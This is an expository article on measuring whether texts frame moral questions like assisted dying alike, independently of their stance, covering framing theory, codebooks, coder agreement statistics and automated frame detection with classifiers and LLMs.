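# Measuring whether texts frame moral questions alike, separately from whether they agree

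## Frames, stances and how they can vary independently

Framing analysis, a branch of communication research, studies what texts treat as the problem in an issue and which considerations they raise or leave out. How a text frames an issue is separate from which side it takes. Two people can disagree about whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill adults die at their request, yet both treat it purely as a question of personal choice. Two others can both support assisted dying for reasons that have little in common. So anyone who wants to know whether public discussion of a moral question is narrowing has to measure the spread of positions and the spread of framings separately. Researchers make both measurements on a corpus, a collection of texts assembled for analysis, such as a year of comments on a forum.

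The topic has gained interest because many people now write with the help of large language models (LLMs), systems trained on large amounts of text to generate and process language. If many writers rely on the same few models, their texts might start to frame moral questions alike even if the writers still disagree.

### What counts as a frame

Much later work starts from the definition of framing in Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame, he wrote, is to pick out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and give them prominence in a text, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral evaluation or a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Coverage that used this frame identified certain civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other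 side. A frame need not perform all four functions. A single sentence may perform several of them, though many sentences perform none.

A comment might frame assisted dying as a question of protecting vulnerable people. The problem is then that ill, old or disabled people may die under pressure, and the cause is their dependence on relatives and on costly care. The moral evaluation is that a decent society protects people who cannot easily protect themselves, and the remedy is some arrangement that prevents the pressure. If the comment instead frames the issue as one of suffering, the problem is pain at the end of life, the cause is disease and the limits of medicine, the moral evaluation is that leaving someone in avoidable agony is cruel, and the remedy is whatever brings relief. In a personal-choice frame the problem is who decides, and in a sanctity-of-life frame it is whether anyone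 may deliberately end a human life at all.

Entman's fourth function is to recommend a remedy. If that makes "legalise it" part of a frame, then opponents by definition cannot share a frame. This can be avoided by recording a text's answer to the policy question separately and keeping in the frame only the kind of remedy that the problem calls for, such as relief or safeguards. In this narrower sense, a frame is a selective way of presenting an issue that sets out what the problem is and which considerations bear on it.

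Researchers also use "frame" in a different sense. In an experiment that Entman describes, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that Program A would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22 percent chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, calls these equivalence frames because they present the same information in logically equivalent ways. Emphasis frames draw attention to different aspects of an issue, such as its moral or economic consequences. The four ways of posing assisted dying are all emphasis frames.

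Some researchers would rather give up emphasis frames. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, object that Entman's definition is so loose that almost any difference in content can pass for a difference in framing. When readers shown two emphasis frames form different opinions, one text may simply have contained the better argument. This is a serious problem for experiments on persuasion, but it matters less for a count of which considerations appear in a corpus, because such a count doesn't measure effects on readers. Equivalence frames would suit this purpose badly, because the choice of wording carries information about the speaker's position. Brugman notes that a speaker who says two-thirds of voters support a policy, when "one-third oppose it" would be just as true, may be hinting at a personal view. Cacciatore and colleagues also complain that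 researchers keep inventing new content categories, study by study, and calling them frames, and this complaint does apply to corpus counts.

Whether two texts count as framing an issue alike depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the categories. De Vreese (2005), in *News framing*, separates issue-specific frames, which fit one topic, from generic frames, which can be found across topics and sometimes across countries. A widely used generic set consists of conflict, human interest, responsibility, morality and economic consequences. A researcher can use that set to compare the framing of assisted dying with that of immigration. But a coder could plausibly file sanctity of life, personal choice and the protection of vulnerable people all under "morality", which would make a varied debate look uniform. Issue-specific frames can preserve those differences, but they don't allow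 comparison across topics.

*What Media Frames Reveal About Stance* (2025) studied 1,184 climate change memes. Its annotators began with five frames from earlier research on Twitter, but split one of them, "action", into four because it turned up far too often. The same memes would have looked more alike under the original five frames than under the resulting eight, so a figure for the variety of frames is hard to interpret without knowing which list was used.

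### Stance, and why a frame does not fix it

A stance is the position that a text takes on a stated proposition, such as for, against or neutral. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026), a review of how language researchers capture viewpoints in text, distinguishes stance from ideology and sentiment. An ideology is a stable system of ideas that a group shares across topics, whereas a stance targets a specific person, policy, event or claim. Sentiment is emotional tone, which can be negative when the stance is favourable, or the reverse. For example, someone who writes "it was obscene that my mother had to beg for three weeks" expresses strongly negative feeling but very probably supports a change in the law.

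The wording of the proposition also matters, because a person can support "the law should allow doctors to help terminally ill adults who ask to die" and oppose the same permission for people who are not dying. The examples below all use the proposition about terminally ill adults.

In *Communicating Climate Change*, Nisbet (2009) warns against confusing frames with policy positions, since any frame can include arguments for, against and neutral. American conservatives opposed climate policy by citing its economic consequences. Environmental advocates then used the same economic frame to argue that investment in clean energy would revitalise the economy. Arguments about assisted dying can also share a frame but take different positions, as the invented examples below illustrate.

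| Frame | An argument for | An argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Some pain at the end of life is beyond the reach of any drug, and death ends it. | Good palliative care relieves most of it, and legalisation would draw money and attention away from that care. |
| Personal choice | It is her life, so it is her decision. | A request that comes out of depression or exhaustion is not a free choice. |
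| Sanctity of life | Reverence for life does not oblige anyone to drag out a dying. | No one may deliberately end a human life, even at its owner's request. |
| Protection of vulnerable people | It happens already, in secret; a law with checks would protect frail patients better. | Old and disabled people will feel that they ought to ask. |

Some of these cells are easier to fill than others. The sanctity argument in favour exists, but a reader would expect to meet the one against far more often. Nisbet likewise says that one position may be more common within a frame. Frame and stance are logically independent, because knowing the frame does not settle the stance. They may well be correlated in an actual corpus, and labelling each text for both would show how closely.

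Annotators can label stance and frame separately. *What Media Frames Reveal About Stance* did this with memes, giving each one a stance and one or more frames. Frames were harder to label than stances, but annotators still agreed fairly well on both. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.83 for stance and above 0.7 for each of the eight frames.

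### Four combinations

Framing diversity is how many frames appear in a set of texts and how evenly they appear. Evenness matters because if 97 of 100 comments are about personal choice and the other three each use a different frame, the set contains four frames but is still nearly uniform. Framing homogeneity is low framing diversity, whatever the spread of stances. Stance diversity is how many positions appear and how evenly they appear. Framing diversity and stance diversity can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. Four invented threads of four comments each can illustrate them.

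| | Low framing diversity | High framing diversity |
|---|---|---|
| **High stance diversity** | Thread A. Two commenters say that the decision belongs to the patient. Two reply that patients who are depressed, or whose families are pressing them, are not deciding freely. | Thread B. One supporter describes a father's agony and another wants legal checks on what doctors already do in secret. One opponent says life is not ours to end, and another doubts that a depressed patient can choose freely. |
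| **Low stance diversity** | Thread C. Four supporters say, in different words, that it is nobody else's business. | Thread D. Four supporters write: one about pain, one about choice, one about checks that would protect frail patients, and one, a believer, about letting a sacred life close in peace. |

Threads A and B each have two comments for and two against, while threads C and D each have four for and none against. Any statistic computed only from positions must therefore give A and B the same value, and C and D the same value. A finer scale, with positions such as "strongly for" and "leaning against", would not help, since the commenters in A and B could be equally firm. Telling the threads in each pair apart requires information about a property of the texts other than position.

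Baden and Springer (2017), in *Conceptualizing viewpoint diversity in news discourse*, criticize studies that judge the variety of news by its tone or political slant, because such measures equate political disagreement with diverse viewpoints. The measures miss cases where opposed preferences rest on one interpretation (thread A) and cases where different interpretations support one policy (thread D). Baden and Springer find similar gaps in other common substitutes, since many different speakers may echo the same few interpretations, and varied language may be a wordy way of expressing just one. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, makes the general point that diversity has meaning only in relation to a chosen context, so a model's outputs can draw on a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially the same thing.

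Thread A has a historical counterpart in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. Entman writes that elites argued over whether to go to war at once or give sanctions more time, with war likely to follow. The news reported both sides, but both defined the problem, explained its causes and judged it morally in the same way. Hardly anyone with influence argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A tally of positions would have recorded the lively dispute but not its narrow range.

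### Whether convergence is a loss

The argument for caring about convergence is that when one frame crowds out the others, people may never meet the considerations that belong to those others, and so can't weigh them. Entman cites survey research on AIDS in which a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. On his reading, most respondents used the considerations the question supplied. The narrowing can also reinforce itself. During the Iraq debate, news organisations did not treat criticism from outside the accepted options as newsworthy, so the criticism won few adherents, and elites felt no pressure to widen the discussion. In a debate about assisted dying that dealt only with personal choice, pressure from tired relatives or the state of palliative care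 could similarly go undiscussed, without anyone having argued that they don't matter.

Entman notes that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, and a reader with a strong prior view may supply the missing considerations unaided. A greater variety of frames is also not always better. Baden and Springer point out that some frames rest on poorer information than others, that people can process only so many viewpoints, and that public debate has to bring these viewpoints together into a decision. They also ask whether different frames merely restate one interpretative repertoire (a shared set of background assumptions), in which case an extra frame adds little.

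A shared frame can also make an argument possible. If one person says "it's her choice" and another says "life is sacred", neither has answered the other. If both are talking about pressure on vulnerable patients, they can ask what evidence there is of such pressure, which safeguards would reduce it, and whether a ban would work better. Thread A may well be more productive than thread B.

How much framing diversity is enough depends partly on what one thinks public debate is for. Baden and Springer describe several answers from democratic theory. On a representative liberal view, a debate is acceptable if the main political actors get a proportionate say, even if they all use similar frames. On a constructionist view, diverse frames are an end in themselves. On a discursive view, participants should test interpretations against one another until they reach a fuller common understanding. Convergence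 could then be a success at the end of a long debate, but at the start it would mean that nobody had tested anything, and a single measurement of framing diversity can't distinguish the two cases.

The worry with LLMs is convergence without debate. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that LLMs favour common patterns over rare ones, in perspective and reasoning as well as in wording, because they generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. They also argue that people who use the models absorb those patterns and pass them on. The step from likely words to likely frames is less certain, because a user can ask for an unusual angle and a likely sentence can belong to any of several frames.

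Suppose a thousand people ask a model to help them write about assisted dying, half of them for and half against. The model keeps to each person's position, so the split stays at five hundred on each side, but it offers nearly all of them the same paragraph on autonomy and the same paragraph on safeguards. Someone who had thought only about pain now also discusses autonomy and safeguards, so individual comments may become richer while the collection becomes more uniform.

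## Building a list of frames that human coders can apply

To find out whether a thousand comments on assisted dying rely on the same few frames, a researcher needs a list of frames and people who can apply it consistently. Media researchers call these people coders, and the written definitions and rules they follow a codebook. The choice of list matters because coders can record only the differences it covers.

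### Where the categories come from

One way to build a list is to read a small sample closely, describe the frames that seem to organise it, and write definitions for coders to apply to a larger sample. This inductive reading can pick up frames nobody expected. But Matthes and Kohring (2008), in *The Content Analysis of Media Frames*, complain that researchers often don't explain how they arrived at their frames. One researcher wrote only that a frame "emerged from the analysis". Researchers risk finding what they were already looking for. Coders who have learned six frames may also misclassify a seventh as one of the six.

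Researchers can also take a fixed list of frames from earlier research. Holli Semetko and Patti Valkenburg turned the five generic news frames, such as conflict and economic consequences, into 20 yes-or-no questions. One asks whether a story refers to economic consequences. Fixed questions make studies easier to compare, but coders can't use them to find a frame missing from the list. The questions also don't always group the same way. A later team used the same five frames, tested statistically which questions went together, and found six groups instead of five.

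Matthes and Kohring prefer to have coders record the parts of a frame and let a computer find the combinations. They demonstrated this on 1,000 *New York Times* articles about biotechnology, 100 from each year between 1992 and 2001. They based the parts on Entman's four functions. For the problem, coders recorded the topic and the main actor. For the cause, they recorded who was responsible for benefits and risks, and for the moral evaluation, what kinds of benefit and risk the article mentioned. As a proxy for the remedy, they recorded positive or negative judgements of biotechnology.

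The researchers turned each code into a yes-or-no variable and dropped those that applied to 5 percent of articles or fewer. They then ran a cluster analysis, which starts with each article as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the differences within groups. A sudden jump in those differences is a sign to stop. For 1992–1996, going from four groups to three raised the measure of difference by 105, and going from three to two raised it by 210, so they kept three frames, which they named Economic Prospect, Genetic Identity and Research Benefit. For 1997–2001 they kept six, including a new one about genetically modified food, while Economic Prospect shrank from 38 to 11 percent of articles.

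Coders' expectations about frames have less influence because the coders never label a whole frame, but Matthes and Kohring still had to choose where to stop clustering and what to call the groups. The clustering also mixes frame with stance. It included positive and negative judgements, so two articles that posed the issue identically but reached opposite verdicts would tend to end up further apart. A study of framing diversity would have to leave those variables out. The rise from three frames to six also doesn't clearly show that coverage became more varied, because the variables differed somewhat between the two periods.

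### The Policy Frames Codebook

Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, wanted categories that would work for any policy issue and still leave room for issue-specific frames. Their Policy Frames Codebook has fourteen broad dimensions, plus "other":

- economic
- capacity and resources
- morality
- fairness and equality
- constitutionality and jurisprudence
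- policy prescription and evaluation
- law and order, crime and justice
- security and defence
- health and safety
- quality of life
- cultural identity
- public opinion
- political
- external regulation and reputation

They drafted the list by brainstorming, tried it on newspaper and television stories, blog posts and tweets, and revised it several times. To test its coverage, they checked how often coders chose "other". Coders chose it as the main frame in at most 1.5 percent of articles on smoking, immigration or same-sex marriage, and for a secondary passage in 6 to 10 percent. Nearly everything therefore fit somewhere on the list, but broad categories would pass this test even if they lumped together quite different ways of presenting an issue.

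The dimensions can contain issue-specific frames. To illustrate, Boydstun and colleagues put both "There is nothing immoral about gay marriage" and "The Bible says marriage is between a man and a woman" under morality. Coders record tone (pro, anti or neutral) separately, so two texts can share a dimension but differ in stance.

Under the updated *Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020), coders can give one sentence several codes, but they also give each article a single primary frame, the one most likely to stick in a reader's mind. Much of the manual deals with boundaries between frames. A complaint that there isn't enough money for a programme counts as both economics and capacity. Steps to stop a threat in advance belong under security, while those to keep people safe if something does happen belong under health and safety.

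The Media Frames Corpus is the main collection of texts coded this way. In *The Media Frames Corpus* (2015), Card, Boydstun and colleagues had 19 undergraduates annotate American newspaper articles, including more than 4,000 on smoking and more than 6,000 on same-sex marriage. The corpus later grew to cover gun control, the death penalty and climate, according to *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025). That paper also repeats a criticism that categories such as "economic" are so broad that they may not separate the frame from the issue.

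The students' averages ranged from 2.0 to 3.7 frames per article. If coders who find more frames labeled this year's comments and coders who find fewer labeled last year's, the number of frames would seem to have risen. A study that compares two periods should therefore give every coder a mix of texts from both.

### How researchers calculate agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of decisions on which two coders match. It flatters them when a frame is rare, because they can match most of the time by both leaving it out. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

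kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders check 100 comments for the sanctity-of-life frame. Each marks five comments, but only two are the same. The coders match on those two and on the 92 that neither marked, so observed agreement is 94 percent. If each had marked five comments at random, they would have matched 90.5 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95). Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it estimates chance from all coders' labels pooled together and can handle more than two coders and missing labels.

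In published studies, raw agreement can be much higher than alpha. *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (2023) reports raw agreement of 0.78 but an alpha of 0.52 for 13 yes-or-no questions about frames. *Actor diversity and viewpoint diversity* (Masini and Van Aelst, 2017), a study of Belgian immigration news, reports raw agreement of 0.97 and an average alpha of 0.65. Masini and Van Aelst take the 0.97 as further evidence of good coding, but a figure that high could come largely from categories that both coders left blank.

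Some researchers correct for chance less severely. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), on the Russo-Ukrainian war, uses a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one half for every yes-or-no label. Its average raw agreement of 85.7 percent became a kappa of 0.71. The sanctity coders would score 0.88 on that measure, even though they agreed on only two of the eight comments that either of them had marked. Reporting that overlap as well helps when a frame is rare, because a count of framing diversity depends on finding rare frames.

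Coders usually agree less about frames than about topics. They can mostly tell whether an article is about immigration from what it mentions, but to decide how it frames immigration they have to judge what it emphasises and implies. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), the same two coders reached a kappa of 0.97 when deciding whether articles were relevant, and 0.84 when labelling seven frames, after two rounds of coding in which they tried to mark only explicit frames and ignore inferred connotations. Such a rule makes coders more consistent, but they miss some of what readers understand. For example, they might give "You wouldn't do it to a dog" no code at all, although most people would recognise it as an argument about suffering.

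Coders sometimes disagree because they have to choose a single frame. In *Framing the News* (2023), two coders picked the main frame of each of 50 headlines, and their agreement was only 0.58. When they discussed the mismatches, they found that sometimes both had good reasons for their choices. Coders also disagree when the definitions of frames overlap. In the war corpus, the two frames with the lowest agreement were Policy and Politics.

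Training seems to improve agreement. Card and colleagues found significantly higher agreement on the primary frame when a later, better-trained group recoded the same immigration articles, though this wasn't a controlled comparison. Agreement on the exact passages that expressed a frame stayed very low, with average alphas between 0.08 and 0.23. The guidelines hardly said where a passage should begin or end, so these figures partly reflect differences in highlighting. Counting frames per comment or per sentence is therefore safer than measuring the length of highlighted text. Card and colleagues also regard some disagreement as information about how different readers understand the same article, which is a reason to keep each coder's labels and not only the agreed ones. Many framing studies report too little about reliability for readers to check how well coders agreed. *What's in a Frame?*,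 Matthes's review of 131 framing studies, lists this among the field's problems.

### Grouping frames into repertoires

Even if coders agreed perfectly, two frames on their list might differ only superficially. Baden and Springer developed the concept of interpretative repertoires to address this problem. They reviewed seven common ways of measuring the diversity of viewpoints in news. The most popular is to count the kinds of speaker. Three others measure position: whether anyone counters the official view, how much the tone varies, and which political side the coverage favours. Position is a poor guide to interpretation, as the invented threads about assisted dying showed. Checking only whether anyone counters the official view has a further weakness, because critics may offer several alternatives or merely deny the official account.

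The remaining three look at how texts describe an issue. Researchers count varied language, count topics or frames, or sort interpretations into very broad "master frames" and ideologies. Baden and Springer accept that counting frames can work if a close reading has first shown that the frames interpret the issue differently. But the result depends on that reading and is hard to compare with results from other debates. A ready-made category such as "economy" may lump together several interpretations, and one interpretation may appear in several categories.

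One proposal is to count two frames as different only if they belong to different repertoires. One person may explain a factory's closure by weak consumer demand and another by the labour market, and they may disagree about whether the closure was good. But they share a repertoire, because both assume that markets explain such events and both judge them by the same standard.

Their procedure has three steps:

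1. The coder identifies the frame. In a news article the headline or opening usually shows what it is about. The coder then asks what caused the problem, how the text evaluates it and on what grounds, and what it recommends.
2. The coder classifies each part. Problems, causes and remedies go into seven "logics of action": believing, desire, compassion, negotiation, exchange, technology and life. The grounds for evaluation go into seven "logics of evaluation". Something may be good because it is true or divine (inspired), wanted (popular), fair and humane (moral), agreed or lawful (civic), profitable (economic), effective (functional) or in balance with nature (ecological).
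3. The researcher looks for combinations that recur across many texts and works out what a person must assume for each to make sense. A recurring combination, together with its assumptions, is a repertoire.

Baden and Springer illustrate the second step with a *Guardian* headline that blamed Greece's problems on the eurozone's lack of a fiscal policy. The problems concern debt and growth, so they fall under exchange. The missing policy falls under negotiation, and so does the remedy, but politicians must first change their minds, which falls under believing. The evaluation is functional, because the complaint is that the arrangement doesn't work.

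Frames from the same repertoire are treated as equivalent when measuring diversity. Frames from different repertoires are complementary if a person could comfortably hold the assumptions behind both, and competing if those assumptions are in tension or contradict each other. On this view, a debate whose repertoires are all compatible is less diverse than one with viewpoints that nobody could accept together.

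In the case of assisted dying, "it is her decision" and "depressed patients aren't deciding freely" would be equivalent, because in both the test is whether the individual chooses freely. An argument about relieving pain would complement them. "Life is not ours to end" would compete with them, because on that view the choice doesn't belong to the patient. The protection frame is harder to place. It belongs with personal choice if pressure on old people is wrong because it spoils their choice, but not if it is wrong because a decent society owes special care to the weak. Coders would have to record why a commenter objects to pressure, which many commenters don't explain.

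The procedure suits news better than forum comments, which often have no headline and only part of a frame. In *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021) asked three media experts to mark Entman's four functions in an opinion piece. All three relied on the article's structure, looking for the problem at the start and the remedy near the end. Baden and Springer acknowledge that their method may overlook an important argument that appears only once, and that it gives extreme views particular weight because the assumptions behind those views stand out. They give no figures for coder agreement.

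### Ready-made categories for moral text

The logics of evaluation are the "orders of worth", with new labels, that the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot used to describe how people justify themselves in disputes. Coders could instead use either of two systems from psychology. *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2025) lists six foundations in moral foundations theory, each with a positive and a negative side: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion, sanctity/degradation and liberty/oppression. Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. A coder might sort the four assisted dying frames as follows.

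| Frame | Moral foundations | Schwartz values | Orders of worth, as relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Care | Benevolence | Moral |
| Personal choice | Liberty or fairness | Self-direction | No clear place |
| Sanctity of life | Sanctity | Tradition | Inspired |
| Protection of vulnerable people | Care | Universalism | Moral |

Moral foundations put suffering and protection in the same category, although ending pain is a different concern from preventing abuse. They also leave out causes, remedies and practical matters such as cost. Islam and Goldwasser add some of the missing detail by recording who acts and who is affected. When a post calls a vaccine blasphemous because its testing used fetal cell lines, they label the foundation as degradation, the vaccine as the harmful actor and Christians as the people affected. The boundaries between foundations remain uncertain, since their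 definition of fairness includes autonomy, which a coder could just as easily put under liberty. The main theoretical criticism is that the foundations may not be separate. The psychologist Kurt Gray, for instance, argues that all moral judgements rest on perceived harm.

Schwartz designed his values to describe what guides people's lives, and researchers usually measure them with questionnaires. The main objection to using them on arguments is that a commenter who cares deeply about tradition may still argue entirely about safeguards. The system includes motives that aren't specifically moral, such as hedonism and power, but leaves out what caused a problem and what would solve it. It separates suffering from protection in the table only because benevolence concerns people close to us and universalism concerns everyone. A plea about a stranger's pain would be coded as universalism instead,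 even though the frame is the same.

Orders of worth deal with public justification, so they cover efficiency and profit as well as morality in the narrow sense. They fit private claims such as "it's her life" less well, because these don't appeal to any common good. Boltanski and Thévenot drew their original orders from a few works of European political philosophy, so critics can reasonably ask how well the orders fit other traditions. Baden and Springer concede that sorting arguments into a fixed set of logics loses nuance.

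### Merging and splitting categories

As with the climate memes, a longer list can make the same texts look more varied. Changing the list can also reverse the direction of a trend. Suppose a forum has 100 comments in each of two years, and each comment uses one frame.

| List | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Four issue-specific frames | 50 suffering, 50 protection | 80 personal choice, 20 sanctity |
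| Moral foundations | 100 care | 80 liberty, 20 sanctity |

Framing became less diverse on the issue-specific list, where the comments went from an even split to a lopsided one, but more diverse on the moral foundations list, where they went from one category to two. The coders applied both lists to the same 200 comments, and they may have made no errors with either.

Masini and Van Aelst had coders use 11 categories in their immigration study, then collapsed these into three: negative viewpoints, migrants as victims, and positive viewpoints. An article that called immigration an economic threat, a cultural threat and an administrative problem would contain three viewpoints on the longer list but only one on the shorter. The three categories also come close to measuring stance, so the analysis could miss much of the variety among arguments on the same side.

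The right level of detail depends on the purpose, but researchers can settle the list before comparing groups and record frames at the finest level that coders can apply reliably. Frames are easy to merge later, but splitting a broad category means reading the texts again. The Policy Frames Codebook nests specific frames within broader categories, so researchers can report diversity at both levels. If the results differ between levels, researchers should check which frames the broader categories combine before concluding that a debate has narrowed.

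## Detecting frames automatically

Coders can label hundreds or perhaps thousands of comments, but a large forum produces far more, so researchers use software to label the rest. The four main kinds of detector work quite differently, as one invented comment can show: "You wouldn't let a dog go through this." Like the earlier dog example, it appeals to suffering without naming it.

### One sentence, four detectors

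The outputs below are invented, but each has the form that such a detector produces.

| Detector | Input | Processing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral word list | The sentence, and a list of words under headings such as care and sanctity | Counts the words that are on the list | Zero under every heading |
| Topic model | The sentence and thousands of other unlabelled comments | Groups comments that use similar language | A group with the keywords "dog, vet, pet, sleep" |
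| Trained classifier | The sentence, after training on several hundred comments with coders' labels | Applies patterns from the labelled comments | Suffering 0.81, personal choice 0.12, sanctity 0.03, protection 0.06 |
| Prompted LLM | The sentence, definitions of the frames and an instruction to answer true or false for each | Generates an answer one token at a time | Suffering true, all others false |

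The word list fails because the sentence contains no moral vocabulary. Readers supply the moral consideration from knowing why vets put dogs down. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, describe this as a general weakness of moral dictionaries, which can process huge collections with little computation but handle context and implicit expressions poorly. A longer list wouldn't help much, because adding "dog" would catch this comment but also one about guide dogs.

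The topic model detects that the comments mention dogs. If an opponent replied, "We put dogs down because they can't tell us what they want," that comment would probably join the same group, even though it is about choice. Comments about a father's cancer and a sister's motor neurone disease might go into separate groups, even if both treat the problem as suffering. The number of topics can therefore be higher or lower than the number of frames. Jumle, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024), in *Finding frames with BERT*, explain that topic models rely mainly on which words occur and how often, whereas a frame also depends on how a text presents its subject.

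Trained classifiers are often versions of BERT, a language model that represents each word in relation to the words around it. Researchers fine-tune it, or adjust it, with labelled examples. It can learn to recognise the dog argument if the examples include similar arguments, but there are few examples of rare frames. In *Clash of the models* (Jumle, 2026), a coder labelled 2,959 paragraphs from Swiss search results about pensions and the environment and found only 14 whose main frame was morality. A search of a few hundred more paragraphs found none, so Jumle left morality out of the classifier, and any count of frames from it would omit morality too.

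An LLM can label frames from definitions alone, and it can also explain its labels. Islam and Goldwasser gave an LLM a post about Fox News hosts who followed strict COVID rules while telling viewers that masks and vaccines were liberal plots. The model labelled the moral foundation as fairness/cheating, the hosts as the harmful actors and the viewers as the people harmed, with the explanation that the hosts were being hypocritical. Human annotators then checked the labels. Such explanations make checking easier, though they may not describe how the model arrived at the labels.

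The wording of the prompt also affects the result. In *Decoding News Narratives*, Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024) asked GPT-4 whether headlines about gun violence were framed. Rewording the question lowered its F1 score from 0.65 to 0.47. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a detector's positive labels that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that it finds), so it is low if either is low. GPT-4 also tended to treat emotional language as framing. Those scores are now dated, but newer studies still find that prompts matter.

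### How much text a frame needs

A detector that labels sentences separately would probably miss the protection frame in this invented example about assisted dying: "Mum said no in March and no again in May. In June my brother filled in the form for her." Neither sentence alone conveys much about assisted dying, but together they suggest pressure on a vulnerable person.

Jumle and colleagues chose paragraphs for this reason, and because whole web pages were likely to contain several frames. A detector for whole articles therefore has to allow more than one label. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that scores nine frames and returns every one that passes a threshold. Its average F1 is about 0.60 across nine languages, three of which were absent from its training data. The tool's interface labels the frames "Topic", which shows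 how easily frames and topics are confused.

Headlines are easier to label but leave a lot out. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of headlines about measles in Bangladesh, an LLM's stance labels agreed closely with human ones (kappa 0.89), but the analysis could not capture nuances in the articles. For a forum, a sensible unit is the whole comment or, for a short reply, the reply together with the comment it answers.

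### A direct comparison on news coverage

The 2025 study *Computational frame analysis revisited* tested people and models on the same 3,314 articles about the American mpox epidemic, published by 131 news outlets between May and October 2022. The models were naive Bayes (a simple classifier that ignores word order), BERT, its newer variant DeBERTa, and three LLMs. The LLMs were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, which are free to download, and Claude Sonnet 4, which is proprietary.

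The first task was to decide whether an article was mainly about mpox. Every model did well on 500 hand-labelled articles, with kappas from 0.80 to 0.95. DeBERTa scored highest, and even naive Bayes, at 0.90, beat all three LLMs. Counting words works well here because an article that repeatedly uses the word "monkeypox" is probably about monkeypox.

For the second task, codebook development, two coders read 100 articles and defined seven frames, including racial disparities, public health failure and human-interest stories. A topic model produced keyword groups that overlapped with four of the seven. An LLM wrote a codebook of 11 frames with readable descriptions. It matched five of the coders' frames, but some of the matches were superficial. Its "Global health cooperation" frame dealt with obstacles to healthcare access around the world, while the coders' "Global relations" frame also covered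 calls to put national interests first. When the researchers had the same model label articles with each codebook, the labels differed.

The third task was to mark which of the coders' seven frames appeared in each of 100 articles. The classifiers and one version of Llama were first trained on 400 other articles.

| Method | Average kappa | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two coders, second round | 0.84 | 0.87 |
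| Claude Sonnet 4, instructions only | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Two coders, first round | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, instructions only | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| DeBERTa | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| BERT | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.28 | 0.43 |

Scores for individual frames varied widely around the averages. Claude's kappa was 0.95 for racial disparities but only 0.42 for epidemic preparedness. DeBERTa did better than Claude on the two most common frames, probably because those frames had the most training examples. Frames that coders found hard at first were mostly hard for the models too. One exception was sexual stigma, where the coders began at 0.66 but Claude scored 0.47.

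The comparison somewhat favours the coders. They discussed their disagreements before the second round, and the models' scores measure agreement with one of those two coders. The researchers also gave an LLM feedback, but this made little difference. Several frames appeared in only about ten of the 100 test articles, so a few different labels could have changed those frames' kappas considerably.

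The study recommends coding a collection of a few hundred articles entirely by hand. For larger collections, it recommends hand-coding 50 to 100 articles as a test set. If the coders' first-round kappa is above 0.6, a single model can label the rest. A trained classifier suits frames that occur in more than 30 percent of articles, if there are a few hundred labelled examples. An LLM suits rarer frames, or projects that can't afford training data. If the first-round kappa is lower, the study recommends combining several models, or models and people, and expecting only moderate agreement. People should still write the codebook. These cut-offs are rules of thumb from one case study. A team that followed them might use different detectors for common and rare frames, and would then have to check each detector's errors before comparing how often the frames occur.

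### Moral foundations, and text from new places

Researchers have tested detectors of moral foundations more widely than detectors of issue-specific frames, because large collections of tweets, Reddit comments and news coded for moral foundations already exist. Fu and Rizoiu achieved one of the best recent results by fine-tuning a Llama model on moral labels and on the words that annotators had marked as evidence for them. Its F1 was 0.72 on both tweets and Reddit comments, and 0.55 on news. On kinds of English text it wasn't trained on, F1 ranged from 0.46 for everyday social norms to 0.67 for short psychology scenarios. On Brazilian Instagram comments, F1 was 0.38.

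In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) relied on prompting instead. An LLM did better when they asked about all five foundations in one prompt than when they used a separate prompt for each. On Reddit comments, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. When Fu and Rizoiu ran this method, its average F1 on Reddit comments was 0.48, well below their own model's. On social norms it scored 0.52, against 0.46 for their model. Fine-tuning therefore gives a model a clear advantage on text like its training data, but that advantage can disappear on other kinds of text. Fu and Rizoiu's model also did better on longer debate arguments (0.54 against 0.49), perhaps because training on marked evidence helps when moral cues are scattered through a passage.

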